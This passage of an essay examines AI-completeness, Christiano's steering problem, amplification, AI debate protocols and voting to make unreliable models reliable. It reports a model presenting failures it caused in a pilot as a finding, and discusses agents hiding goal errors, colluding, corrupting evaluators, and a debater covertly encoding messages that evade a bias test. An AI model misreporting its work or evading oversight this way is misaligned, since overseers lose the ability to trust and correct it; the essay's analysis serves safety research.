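Machines now do research mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a model that had already helped solve long-open problems scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written version is 1,147 pages long and had not been released.

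Skill at mathematics has not brought equal skill at software engineering, a neighbouring subject. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions for single fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar pattern on GDPx, a test with 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering.

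These scores don't test McCarthy's idea, because the models attempted the programming tasks directly. To test it, someone would have to state a programming job as a theorem and have the model prove it. That can work for a sorting routine but not for a clear chart or a well-run conference. A programmer who uses one of these models therefore faces the same obstacle Christiano described in 2014.

### Epoch AI's study of real work

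Epoch AI also tested whether models can do the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

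In *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), graders checked each model's work against lists of what Epoch expects from a person who does the task. A model's score was the share of items its work met, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The paper reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met mostly the easy items, so meeting two-thirds of them doesn't mean doing two-thirds of the job.

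Some of the failures were basic errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff had begun using it to make such charts.

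The next round, in November, included newer models and had the same result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index.

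That gap counts against treating a high benchmark score as mastery of an AI-complete task. If the benchmarks measured an ability from which the others follow, two models with equal scores should be about equally useful at work. With so few tasks, some of the 17 points could be due to chance. Astra may also be capable of better work, because Epoch gave it the jobs directly and did not try to design a program around it.

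The employee standard is also stricter than Hugh's because it compares a model with a designer on graphics and with a researcher on research. Few individuals would pass in all five areas. An excellent mathematician might also produce a cluttered chart. The study is good evidence that these models can't replace Epoch's staff, but weaker evidence that they fall below one ordinary person in every area.

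### Text prediction

Text prediction has the best case for being AI-complete of all the candidates, because almost any question can be posed as text to continue. Continuing "The capital of Peru is" requires a fact, continuing an English sentence followed by "In French:" requires a translation, and continuing a theorem followed by "Proof:" requires a proof. The programmer can write the request in ordinary language instead of an unfamiliar encoding.

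GPT-3, released in 2020, also provided something close to a clean test of claims about AI-completeness, because OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, mostly in pages from the web. With a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, answer factual questions, add small numbers and get close to 90% on Winograd schemas, without separate training for any of these tasks. The translation systems of 2018 and the pronoun resolvers of 2019 had not shown a comparable range of abilities. Still, GPT-3 was well below a skilled person at most of what it could do, and it often made things up.

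Text prediction fails Christiano's definition, which requires that *human-level* performance be enough. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next piece of text on web pages, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. Models had therefore passed human level at prediction while they were still poor at most other things. The evidence better fits the claim that prediction far beyond human level brings many other abilities, some at a high standard.

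Even a perfect predictor would be awkward to use, because it continues a text the way it would probably have continued. If beginners on a forum usually get a question wrong, the predictor will usually give the wrong answer too. Given a list of exam questions, it may add another question instead of answering them. Someone who wants a proof that no one has found must write an opening that only a correct proof could follow. Stating the theorem isn't enough, because many documents that open with a famous theorem go on to give a faulty proof.

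Developers dealt with this mainly by training the models further. In 2022 OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers written by people, and then on people's rankings of its own answers. Users preferred a fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. From 2024, developers also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to pre-training (mostly text prediction), reinforcement learning and alignment work.

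Further training changes the box, whereas AI-completeness is about what a programmer can do from outside it. Perhaps the training only brings out abilities that the model had already learned from prediction, in which case a good enough prompt might do the same. The small model that people preferred to one more than a hundred times its size suggests this, since it had probably learned less from prediction and was easier to use. Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics seems more like practice that adds new abilities. Researchers could test this by building the best program they can around a model trained only on prediction, then comparing it with the same model after further training.

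### False claims or limited tasks

One reading of this record is that the claims were false. Researchers assumed that machines would need general intelligence to translate or resolve pronouns because people use it for those tasks, but narrower methods were enough. The other reading is that machines have mastered only limited versions of the tasks, such as translating separate news sentences or chatting for five minutes, and that the full versions may still be AI-complete.

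Replacing the box with Hugh helps to tell the two readings apart. Suppose a programmer uses a translation box to build a program that answers medical questions. If the program works when Hugh translates but fails with the machine, the machine hasn't mastered the version of the task that matters, which supports the second reading. If it fails with Hugh too, human-level translation isn't enough for that program. One failed program proves little, since a better one might exist, but repeated failures by capable programmers would be fair evidence for the first reading.

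Researchers could also vary the size of the task. They would train one system to translate single sentences, another to translate whole documents and a third to translate every kind of text, then give programmers black-box access to each. On the second reading, the systems trained on broader tasks should give programmers more of the other abilities. The systems would have to learn from translations alone, because otherwise nobody could tell where the extra abilities came from.

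The second reading is testable only if its defenders say in advance which version of the task would be enough. Otherwise, whenever a machine masters a task but lacks the other abilities that were supposed to follow, they can reply that the real task was wider. An eight-hour Turing test with expert judges is specific enough, since a machine could pass it and still lack those abilities, but "full human-level conversation" is too vague. It may also be getting harder to say what a machine lacks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and finds its remaining weaknesses hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

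Widening a task also makes the claim that it is AI-complete less informative. The unlimited Turing test is AI-complete only because it already contains the other tasks. Such a claim is informative only when the task does not already include most of the abilities that a solution is supposed to supply.

The first reading fits Winograd schemas better, because Levesque described the test before machines passed it. The limited versions of translation and the Turing test were clearly not AI-complete, and few people have said which wider versions would be. Models that predict text could do many of the other tasks, but only when they were already much better than people at predicting text.

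## Designing a useful program around a black box

A question-answering box does nothing until a program sends it a question, so even if every answer is as good as Hugh's, the programmer still has to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Christiano judges the finished program by whether it could take Hugh's place.

### As useful as Hugh

To be as useful as Hugh for a purpose X, a program P must be able to replace H, the box that consults him, in every project that uses H for X, without needing many more resources. Suppose X is choosing the talks for a conference with 300 submissions. One project might send each paper to three copies of H and accept the papers with the highest average scores, which takes 900 calls. Another might give all the papers to a single copy and ask it to choose the full set of talks. P has to work in both projects. A project may run as many copies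 of H as its resources allow, so P must use few enough resources to run in similar numbers.

The definition refers to X because no program could replace Hugh for every purpose. Some purposes require Hugh himself, such as signing his own lease or attending his sister's wedding. Without X, these purposes would disqualify every program. In *The steering problem*, Christiano informally calls a program "as useful" as Hugh in general when it is as useful for the tasks people care about most.

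Limits on human labour, time and side effects are just as necessary. Without a limit on human labour, P could hire ten experienced organisers, and the boxes would contribute nothing. The limit on time rules out the program that wrote a reply one bit at a time, since it needed 1,000 calls where H needed one. The limit on side effects rules out a program that fills the hall by sending daily emails to every academic in Europe.

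Christiano doesn't have to define "well-motivated", because the program must be as useful as Hugh no matter who Hugh is. Suppose two people have exactly the same abilities, but only one of them cares whether the conference goes well. A box that matches one person's abilities also matches the other's, so the programmer has the same boxes and the same program in both cases. That program must be as useful as either person, including the one who cares.

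### Three ways to fail at running a conference

Writing down the goal, imitating past organisers and maximising measured satisfaction all fail at running a conference, but a better box affects each failure differently.

Suppose the organisers give a planning box a goal that covers attendance, cost and the quality of the papers, but forget to require that the audience can hear the speakers. A mediocre planner may book an ordinary lecture hall because it finds nothing better, while an excellent one finds a disused aircraft hangar that is cheaper and holds more people. Christiano also worried that an agent with an almost correct goal would have a reason to hide the error, because the organisers would change the goal if they noticed.

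He thought it more promising to specify how a system should learn what is good. One such method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The system also needs an account of the person's mistakes. If an organiser once booked a noisy hotel, for example, it has to work out whether she likes noise or had run out of time.

Improving the box's predictions helps imitation only until they are perfect, when the conference is as good as the organiser's own. With imperfect predictions, the conference may be much worse. For example, suppose the organiser always held the event in March because her university lent her a hall that month. If the records include the date but not the reason, a program that copies the date will pay full price for a hall.

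When a box optimises measured satisfaction, making it more capable can make things worse. If the organisers ask one question on the last evening, the easiest way to raise the score may be to serve free wine just before people answer. A more capable box will find more tricks like this. Christiano listed several partial remedies, including random audits, agents that check other agents, and splitting the work among agents with different values. He knew of no compelling way to combine them, and the agents might collude.

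A person could instead approve every decision. Christiano considered this appropriate while AI systems were fairly limited, but he asked readers to imagine a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion machines. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would have two hours for each machine if there were a billion, and about seven seconds if there were a trillion. Approval would also be too slow for decisions like how to handle a single web search. And people couldn't usefully supervise machines much more capable than themselves, just as an undergraduate can't usefully supervise a team of world-class physicists.

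### What unlimited computation leaves unsolved

More computing power does not fix any of this. Christiano's box that runs any algorithm in one step could find the best plan for any goal the organisers wrote down, including the one that leads to the hangar. With enough data, it might also produce a perfect model of an organiser, but the programmer would still need an algorithm that takes the model and returns what the organiser wants.

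*The state of the steering problem* distinguishes two approaches to this. A "white box" method involves examining why a person made a decision and trying to work out what they really wanted. Suppose the organiser cancels the poster session because she misremembers how many people came last year. A perfect model of her would contain the faulty memory and every step from it to her decision, but Christiano did not know what kind of algorithm could classify her instruction as an error, however long it ran.

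A "black box" method relies only on what people would say or do under suitable conditions. It treats a user's instruction as a mistake if she would withdraw it after thinking for long enough and hearing an explanation. All of Christiano's candidate solutions use human judgement this way. The disadvantage is that the system will carry out a mistaken instruction that the user would never withdraw, even if its model of her contains everything needed to find the mistake.

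A programmer with unlimited computation could run this test by simulating the organiser while she thinks for a thousand years. The programmer would still have to choose the conditions under which she thinks, and trust what she says at the end. Christiano's solution for a question-answerer has the same weakness.

### A solution for a question-answerer

Christiano's candidate solution for a question-answerer matches his proposal in *Safe AI from question-answering*. For every decision, the program queries the box for the option the user would choose after considering the situation "at great length". The box only needs to interpret mathematical notation, because the programmer formally defines both the user and the setting in which the user deliberates. This imagined deliberation may involve founding new branches of science or simulating a whole civilisation.

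Christiano proved that this program makes the best possible use of the box. He assumed that the imagined user gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then picks one of two options at random, with probabilities that differ by as much as the utilities do. If the options lead to utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the user picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Choosing the better option therefore raises both the utility and the chance of matching the user by 0.2.

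Let A be the program and let B be any other way of making the decisions, such as asking Hugh. Let $V_t$ be the expected utility if B makes the first $t$ decisions and A makes the rest. When B reaches decision $t$, its chance of matching the user exceeds A's by $V_t - V_{t-1}$. Over $n$ decisions, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(P(\text{B is right at } t) - P(\text{A is right at } t)\big) = V_n - V_0.$$

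Here $V_n$ is the utility of letting B decide everything and $V_0$ is the utility of letting A do so. If Hugh would do better than the program, he must be right more often on a question picked at random from those he would face. But the contract rules out any collection of questions on which people can expect Hugh to beat the box.

The proof requires that the box is "never predictably worse" than Hugh, even slightly. If the box is right 0.1 percentage points less often than Hugh, the loss over 1,000 decisions can add up to 1, the whole range of utility.

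The contract must also hold for questions that nobody can score. No one can run the deliberation, so no one can train the box on such questions or check whether the definition is reasonable. The imagined user's experiences are also unlike ordinary life. Christiano mentioned that the user might become convinced they were in a simulation and start behaving erratically. He thought a failure would probably be harmless because the system would not work at all.

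### A solution for a powerful predictor

Christiano described his solution for a very powerful predictor as "promising but unsatisfying". In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines spending a few days on a question with the help of a function $J$, which instantly answers any other question he asks. $R^J$ denotes the answers he gives with this help. If $R^J = J$, then $J$ gives exactly the answers he would give himself after the same process, and he calls $J$ his considered judgement.

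Chess shows why this could be powerful. To find out whether White can win from a position, he asks $J$ about the position after each possible move. Each answer comes from a version of him who does the same, down to positions that are already checkmate. He would judge any position perfectly while looking only one move ahead.

A program can approximate $J$ with a predictor and a log of past questions and answers. It usually predicts his answer. One time in a hundred, he answers the question himself, using the predictor as his $J$, and the program adds the question and his answer to the log.

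Christiano found a serious flaw in his first version, which trained the predictor on random questions. Nearly all random strings are meaningless, so a predictor could get 99.999% of them right and still be wrong about every real question. In the second version, the predictor also learns to forecast which questions people ask it, and the program draws the training questions from that forecast. The contract's guarantee covers only specified inputs, and this change makes them match the inputs in use.

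This is an advantage over the question-answerer, because developers can test the predictor thoroughly and train it on the predictions that matter. But the predictor has to be extremely good. *Human in counterfactual loop*, another post on Christiano's blog, describes a simpler use of prediction that is easier to scale down. A system consults a person on perhaps one in 100,000 of its decisions, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. The person can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in a second. With a strong predictor, every failure is either a wrong prediction or something the person would also have got wrong. A weak predictor may make errors that a human overseer would have caught, but Christiano thought its failures would at least not come from having different preferences.

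### A solution for a reinforcement learner

Christiano was least sure of his solution for reinforcement and supervised learners, although it would be the most valuable. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, he explains that almost any algorithm that performs well across real environments can also earn high rewards in a series of separate episodes. A solution for this box would therefore cover nearly every other powerful AI system. His contract here differs from the one in the 2014 document. It requires the learner's total reward over any sequence of episodes to be almost as large as a particular person's. The shortfall, called regret, measures how much training the learner needs to catch up.

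*Concrete approval-directed agents* sets out a design for such a learner. One learner proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. Otherwise, a second learner may challenge the proposal. A human operator then scores the proposal and the challenge, with help from as many assistants of the same kind as she needs. The learners train to earn high scores, so they are supposed to always act as if she might be about to review them.

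The contract guarantees only high scores, so the scores have to reflect what the operator wants. Christiano said this depended on three hopes. The learners must be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. The operator and her assistants must be able to judge those explanations as if she were as smart as the assistants. And the learners must be unable to corrupt the evaluation, for example with a proposal that impairs her judgement when she reads it. He had once included a less intelligent filter to screen what she read, but removed it because the learners might find ways to communicate with it, which he said might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

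All of his solutions also assume access to a modest amount of human labour. They remain vulnerable to failures at critical moments, which he noted could be correlated across many AI systems. How much that matters depends on how errors combine, which the next section covers.

### Iterated amplification

The operator's assistants are the basis of iterated amplification, in which a person and a weak assistant together produce the training data for a stronger one. Suppose an organiser can reliably pick the better of two papers and has to find the best of 1,024. In the first round, an assistant learns from her choices to pick the better of two papers. In the second, she receives four papers, has the assistant pick the better of each pair, and compares the two winners herself. A new assistant trains on these results until it can pick the best of four in one call. The lists double in length each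 round, so after ten rounds an assistant can pick the best of all 1,024 papers in one call, although the organiser has never compared more than two at a time.

*Humans consulting HCH* describes the ideal that this process approximates. A person consults a machine that perfectly imitates what she would say if she could consult such a machine, and so on without end. Christiano considered this his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment".

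Amplification needs more from the learner than the Hugh-level contract provides. That contract requires the learner to do as well as Hugh would after seeing the same examples. By the tenth round, the examples are lists of 1,024 papers with the winner marked. Hugh can't read that many papers in the time one call takes, so he would be guessing, and a box that only matches him may guess too. The learner therefore has to meet the much stronger requirement of matching Hugh *with his assistants*. The organiser could avoid this by having the first assistant run the whole tournament. That needs only the original contract, but it takes 1,023 calls instead of one and may be too inefficient to count as useful.

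The design also depends on the person's abilities. *Learn policies or goals?* finds grounds for optimism as long as the person and the AI together are smart enough to evaluate what the AI does. Christiano pointed out that a four-year-old would play terrible chess even with access to their own considered judgement, presumably because they wouldn't know to ask about each move. Adults may have similar gaps. Choosing a conference programme is harder to split up than finding the best paper, because the 60 best papers could all be on the same topic.

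### Debate before a judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to reduce what the person has to judge. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the person picks the winner. The idea is that an honest debater can keep pointing to the weakest part of the other side's case until the person has only a small question to decide.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Her written plan says which studies to find, which to exclude for clear methodological flaws, and how to combine the rest. An AI system, Alice, carries out the plan and records every step. A second system, Bob, can stop Alice at any step to dispute it, and a judge then checks only that step.

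If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, this takes a fixed number of judgements, however long the plan is. But people disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the main theorem uses a stochastic oracle. Each question has its own fixed probability of a yes, and the oracle draws a new, independent answer each time it is asked. Alice must therefore state the probability that people would say yes. If she says that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a study and Bob objects, the judge asks many raters and checks whether the share is close to three quarters.

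The theorem requires that small changes in human judgement have a limited effect on the conclusion. Let $M^O(x)$ be the result of following plan $M$ on question $x$ with oracle $O$. The plan is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every other oracle $O'$,

$$\sup_x \big|P[M^{O}(x)=1] - P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| \;\le\; K \,\sup_z \big|P[O(z)=1] - P[O'(z)=1]\big|.$$

The right side has the largest difference between the oracles on any query $z$, and the left side has the largest resulting difference in the conclusion. A plan that picks one of 100 judgements at random and returns it has $K = 1$. If a plan instead returns yes only when all 100 judgements are yes, lowering the chance of each yes from 99% to 98% lowers the chance of a final yes from 37% to 13%, so $K$ is at least 23.

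Suppose a $K$-Lipschitz plan with $T$ steps outputs yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. Then there is a debate protocol in which an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is yes, whatever Bob does. When the answer is no and Bob is honest, Alice wins with probability at most 2/5, whatever she does. Both bounds hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The honest side needs about $K^2 T \log T$ steps of work, and the judge needs about $K^2$ human judgements, ignoring constant factors. The debate must allow cross-examination, in which each side can question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate.

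The number of judgements does not grow with $T$, which is the main advantage, but the constants are very large. With the published protocol's constants and $K = 1$, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgements of the same question, because the judge has to detect differences in probability as small as 1/600. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical protocol would need much smaller ones.

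Much of this work is needed because judgements are random. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers problems that a circuit of simple logical operations can solve. Alice writes down the result of every operation, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge looks up that operation and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits. This version assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake.

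Both results depend on the judge's contract for single steps. In the caffeine example, the theorem defines the right answer by what raters say, so if most raters miss a certain kind of flaw, an honest debate will reproduce their mistake. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some set of questions. The debaters also have a contract, which is to predict human judgement accurately on any question that comes up. Finally, the plan must be one that a sufficiently patient person could check in full.

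That last condition matters because a dishonest debater can sometimes produce an argument with a flaw that an equally capable opponent can't find in reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offered a protocol that avoids this problem when claims break down into parts in a stable enough way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on it with a simple rule that Alice loses if her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors.

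Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one she misrepresented. If she says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, so he would have to check all 50. Under the new rule, he can win by pointing out that a single error could reverse the result.

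Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with $\rho$, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. If each paper's correctness depends on further claims of the same kind, down to a depth of $d$, Bob reaches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. At a depth of three, this probability is at least one in 64. With 99 parts at each level, checking everything would instead mean examining 970,299 claims. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only as a black box. To reduce the number of judgements further, a designer would need to know something about how people judge, which the black-box model leaves out.

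In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve when they questioned a single AI adviser instead. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

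Debate helped the human judges, but guessing would have scored 50%, so a single judge's verdict would be a poor basis for anything important. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and the debates did not narrow the dispute to one step that the judge could check. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to competing arguments than about the protocols in the theorems.

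### Correct verdicts with side effects

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways nobody asked for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The claim is true and all the evidence is accurate, but the debater picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, a question the judge was not considering.

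They show that the 2023 protocol leaves room for this. Alice's probabilities only have to be close enough to survive a challenge, so she can shift all of them slightly up to convey one message or slightly down to convey another. For $K = 1$, a shift of just under 1/2,400 changes her chance of winning by less than 1.4 percentage points. The transcript's information about her message grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the shift and $T$ the number of steps, until the message is fully disclosed. With a shift of that size, and ignoring constants, the transcript reveals a substantial amount about the message after about 5.8 million steps. Each step writes one bit, so the transcript would be roughly as long as a novel, which is long for a debate but not for the record of a large research project.

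Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a steady bias across many steps. If he can examine 10,000 steps together, a constant shift of 1/15,000 makes Alice lose almost every time, while an honest Alice still wins at least three fifths of the time when she is right. Checking so many steps takes the judge more work. The test also measures only the average error, so Alice could evade it by raising the odd-numbered probabilities and lowering the even-numbered ones in a pattern the recipient knew.

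The debate theorems cover only who wins, so they do not exclude this behaviour. Christiano's definition of usefulness can exclude it, because it requires that a program replacing Hugh have no significant extra side effects. A debating system that is right about the bridge but misleads the judge about who is to blame could fail that requirement.

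## Calculating the effect of errors in the black box

The program that looked for three mutual friends failed after one wrong answer, and Christiano's proof for a question-answerer no longer holds if the box is even slightly less accurate than Hugh. No trained system is right every time, so a programmer needs to know how much a given error rate affects the program's results. The simplest way to find out is to replace "always right" with "right with probability $p$" and redo the arithmetic.

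### Errors over many steps

When a program needs $t$ correct answers in a row, and each is right with probability $p$ regardless of the earlier answers, the chance that all are right is $p^t$. With a box that is right 99% of the time, the program gets through 10 steps on about 90% of attempts, 100 steps on 37%, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. The program that wrote a reply one bit at a time needed 1,000 answers, so to produce a faultless reply nine times out of ten, it would need a box that made one error in about 9,500 answers.

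Setting $p^t = 0.5$ gives the length at which the program succeeds half the time:

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

The 50% length is about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$, fewer than seven at 0.9 and about 693 at 0.999. When errors are rare, it is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks tiny on a chart, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 138.

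The calculation assumes that $p$ is constant, that errors are independent, and that the program never corrects a mistake. The third assumption is the easiest to change, because a program can call the black box again.

### Asking the same question again

Whether repeating a query helps depends on how the box produces its answers. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) studies this with a stochastic-oracle Turing machine, a program that can toss coins and query an oracle that draws its responses at random. The probability of each response can depend on the query, the input and their earlier exchanges. A *cached-response* oracle stores its first response to a query and returns it every time the program repeats that query. A *fresh-response* oracle draws a new, independent response on every call.

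A box might answer yes 90% of the time if a claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false, a program that accepts one answer is right 65% of the time, the average of 90% and 40%. Wang proves that with cached responses and only one useful query, no program can be right with probability above $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ measures how far apart the box's answer probabilities are in the two cases. Here $d$ is 0.3, so the maximum is 65%.

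If each response is fresh, the program can ask 100 times. It will get about 90 yeses if the claim is true and about 60 if it is false, so a rule that accepts the claim after 77 or more yeses will be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. A simple majority vote would be useless because the result would nearly always be yes. Choosing the threshold of 77 requires knowing how often the box answers yes in each case, which Wang assumes an engineer has measured.

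Fresh answers are most useful when the program can score them, for example with a test suite for code or a proof checker for proofs. The program can then keep asking until an answer passes, so even a box that is usually wrong can be a good component. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the program needs ten attempts on average, and 29 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success.

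Without a score, the program can only count answers. If there are two possible answers and the box gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. At 40% accuracy, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and more votes make it worse. The program also needs many more votes as accuracy falls towards 50%. For a 99% chance that the majority is right, it needs five votes at 90% accuracy, roughly 130 at 60%, and roughly 13,500 at 51%.

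A language model generates each answer afresh by sampling text at random, but its answers can be nearly as repetitive as cached ones. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which tests language models as representatives of human voters, reports that Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Using five runs instead of one gave no measurable improvement for the group that the models represented worst.

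Repetition can also be dangerous when the box acts on the world. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) extends the model to systems that remember earlier calls and can change files or databases. The same query may then have a different chance of success each time, and a mistake may put the goal permanently out of reach instead of just requiring another query. For example, an agent's actions might make progress 90% of the time, fail harmlessly 9% of the time and ruin the project 1% of the time. Even if the agent can retry harmless failures forever, it completes each step with probability 0.9/0.91, or about 98.9%, and finishes 69 steps only 47% of the time.

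### Voting on every step

Voting can make very long tasks possible if the program takes a vote on each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule in which the program keeps asking for the next step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. For their calculation, they assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. The right answer then gets each vote with probability $p$ and the rival with probability $1-p$.

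Consider any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it must contain $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that the rival wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The original is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever $w$ is. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the right answer's total chance of winning is also that many times the rival's. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

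$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

Meyerson and his co-authors applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ = 1,048,575 moves. If each answer is right with probability 0.99, the formula gives these results:

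| Lead required | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the first four votes usually agree. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. These figures depend heavily on $p$. At $p = 0.6$, the program would need a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step for a 95% chance of finishing.

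Voting on larger blocks takes far more computation. At 99% accuracy per move, only about one in 23,000 answers would get a block of 1,000 moves entirely right, so the program would have to generate a huge number of answers before the same correct block appeared several times.

### The million-step experiment

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call gave the model the rules, a standard strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions, which the program passed to the next call.

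On a random sample of 10,000 steps, the model's error rate was 0.22%. Without voting, it would have had an even chance of getting through about 315 steps without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes would have given it less than a 1% chance of finishing the puzzle, and a lead of three about 99%, so three was chosen.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projected a cost of about $3,500 using GPT-4.1 mini, which was neither the cheapest nor the most accurate model but was the best choice overall. GPT-4.1 nano cost a quarter as much per unit of text, but it got 36% of steps wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes and cost about $41,900 in total. The reasoning model o3-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, with an error rate of 0.18%, but would have cost $9,400. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost, at $1,700, but the service that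 ran it was less reliable than OpenAI's.

During the run, the program discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (the units of text a model produces) or in the wrong format, then queried the model again. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

This is strong evidence that voting can make an unreliable component very reliable when the steps are small and the plan is known. It is weaker evidence about tasks where the hard part is finding the plan, because every prompt included the strategy. A conventional program of a few lines also solves the puzzle. In a small additional experiment, the same model had to split up multiplication problems itself, and with enough votes the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

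Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they made errors cluster. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the program accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting, and discarding those answers prevented some of these double errors.

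In an earlier check, two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common. Each run would have had only about 22 errors. The check could rule out a strong tendency to fail on the same steps, but it could easily miss a few bad steps in a million.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In two sample answers that lost, the model mistook the disk at the wrong end of a list for the top disk on its peg, so both answers chose the same illegal move. They differed only in where they wrote the moved disk in the new list. Because votes had to match on both the move and the resulting positions, the wrong votes were split between two candidates. If the program had compared only the moves, those votes would have counted together against the right answer.

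### Steps where a wrong answer is the likeliest

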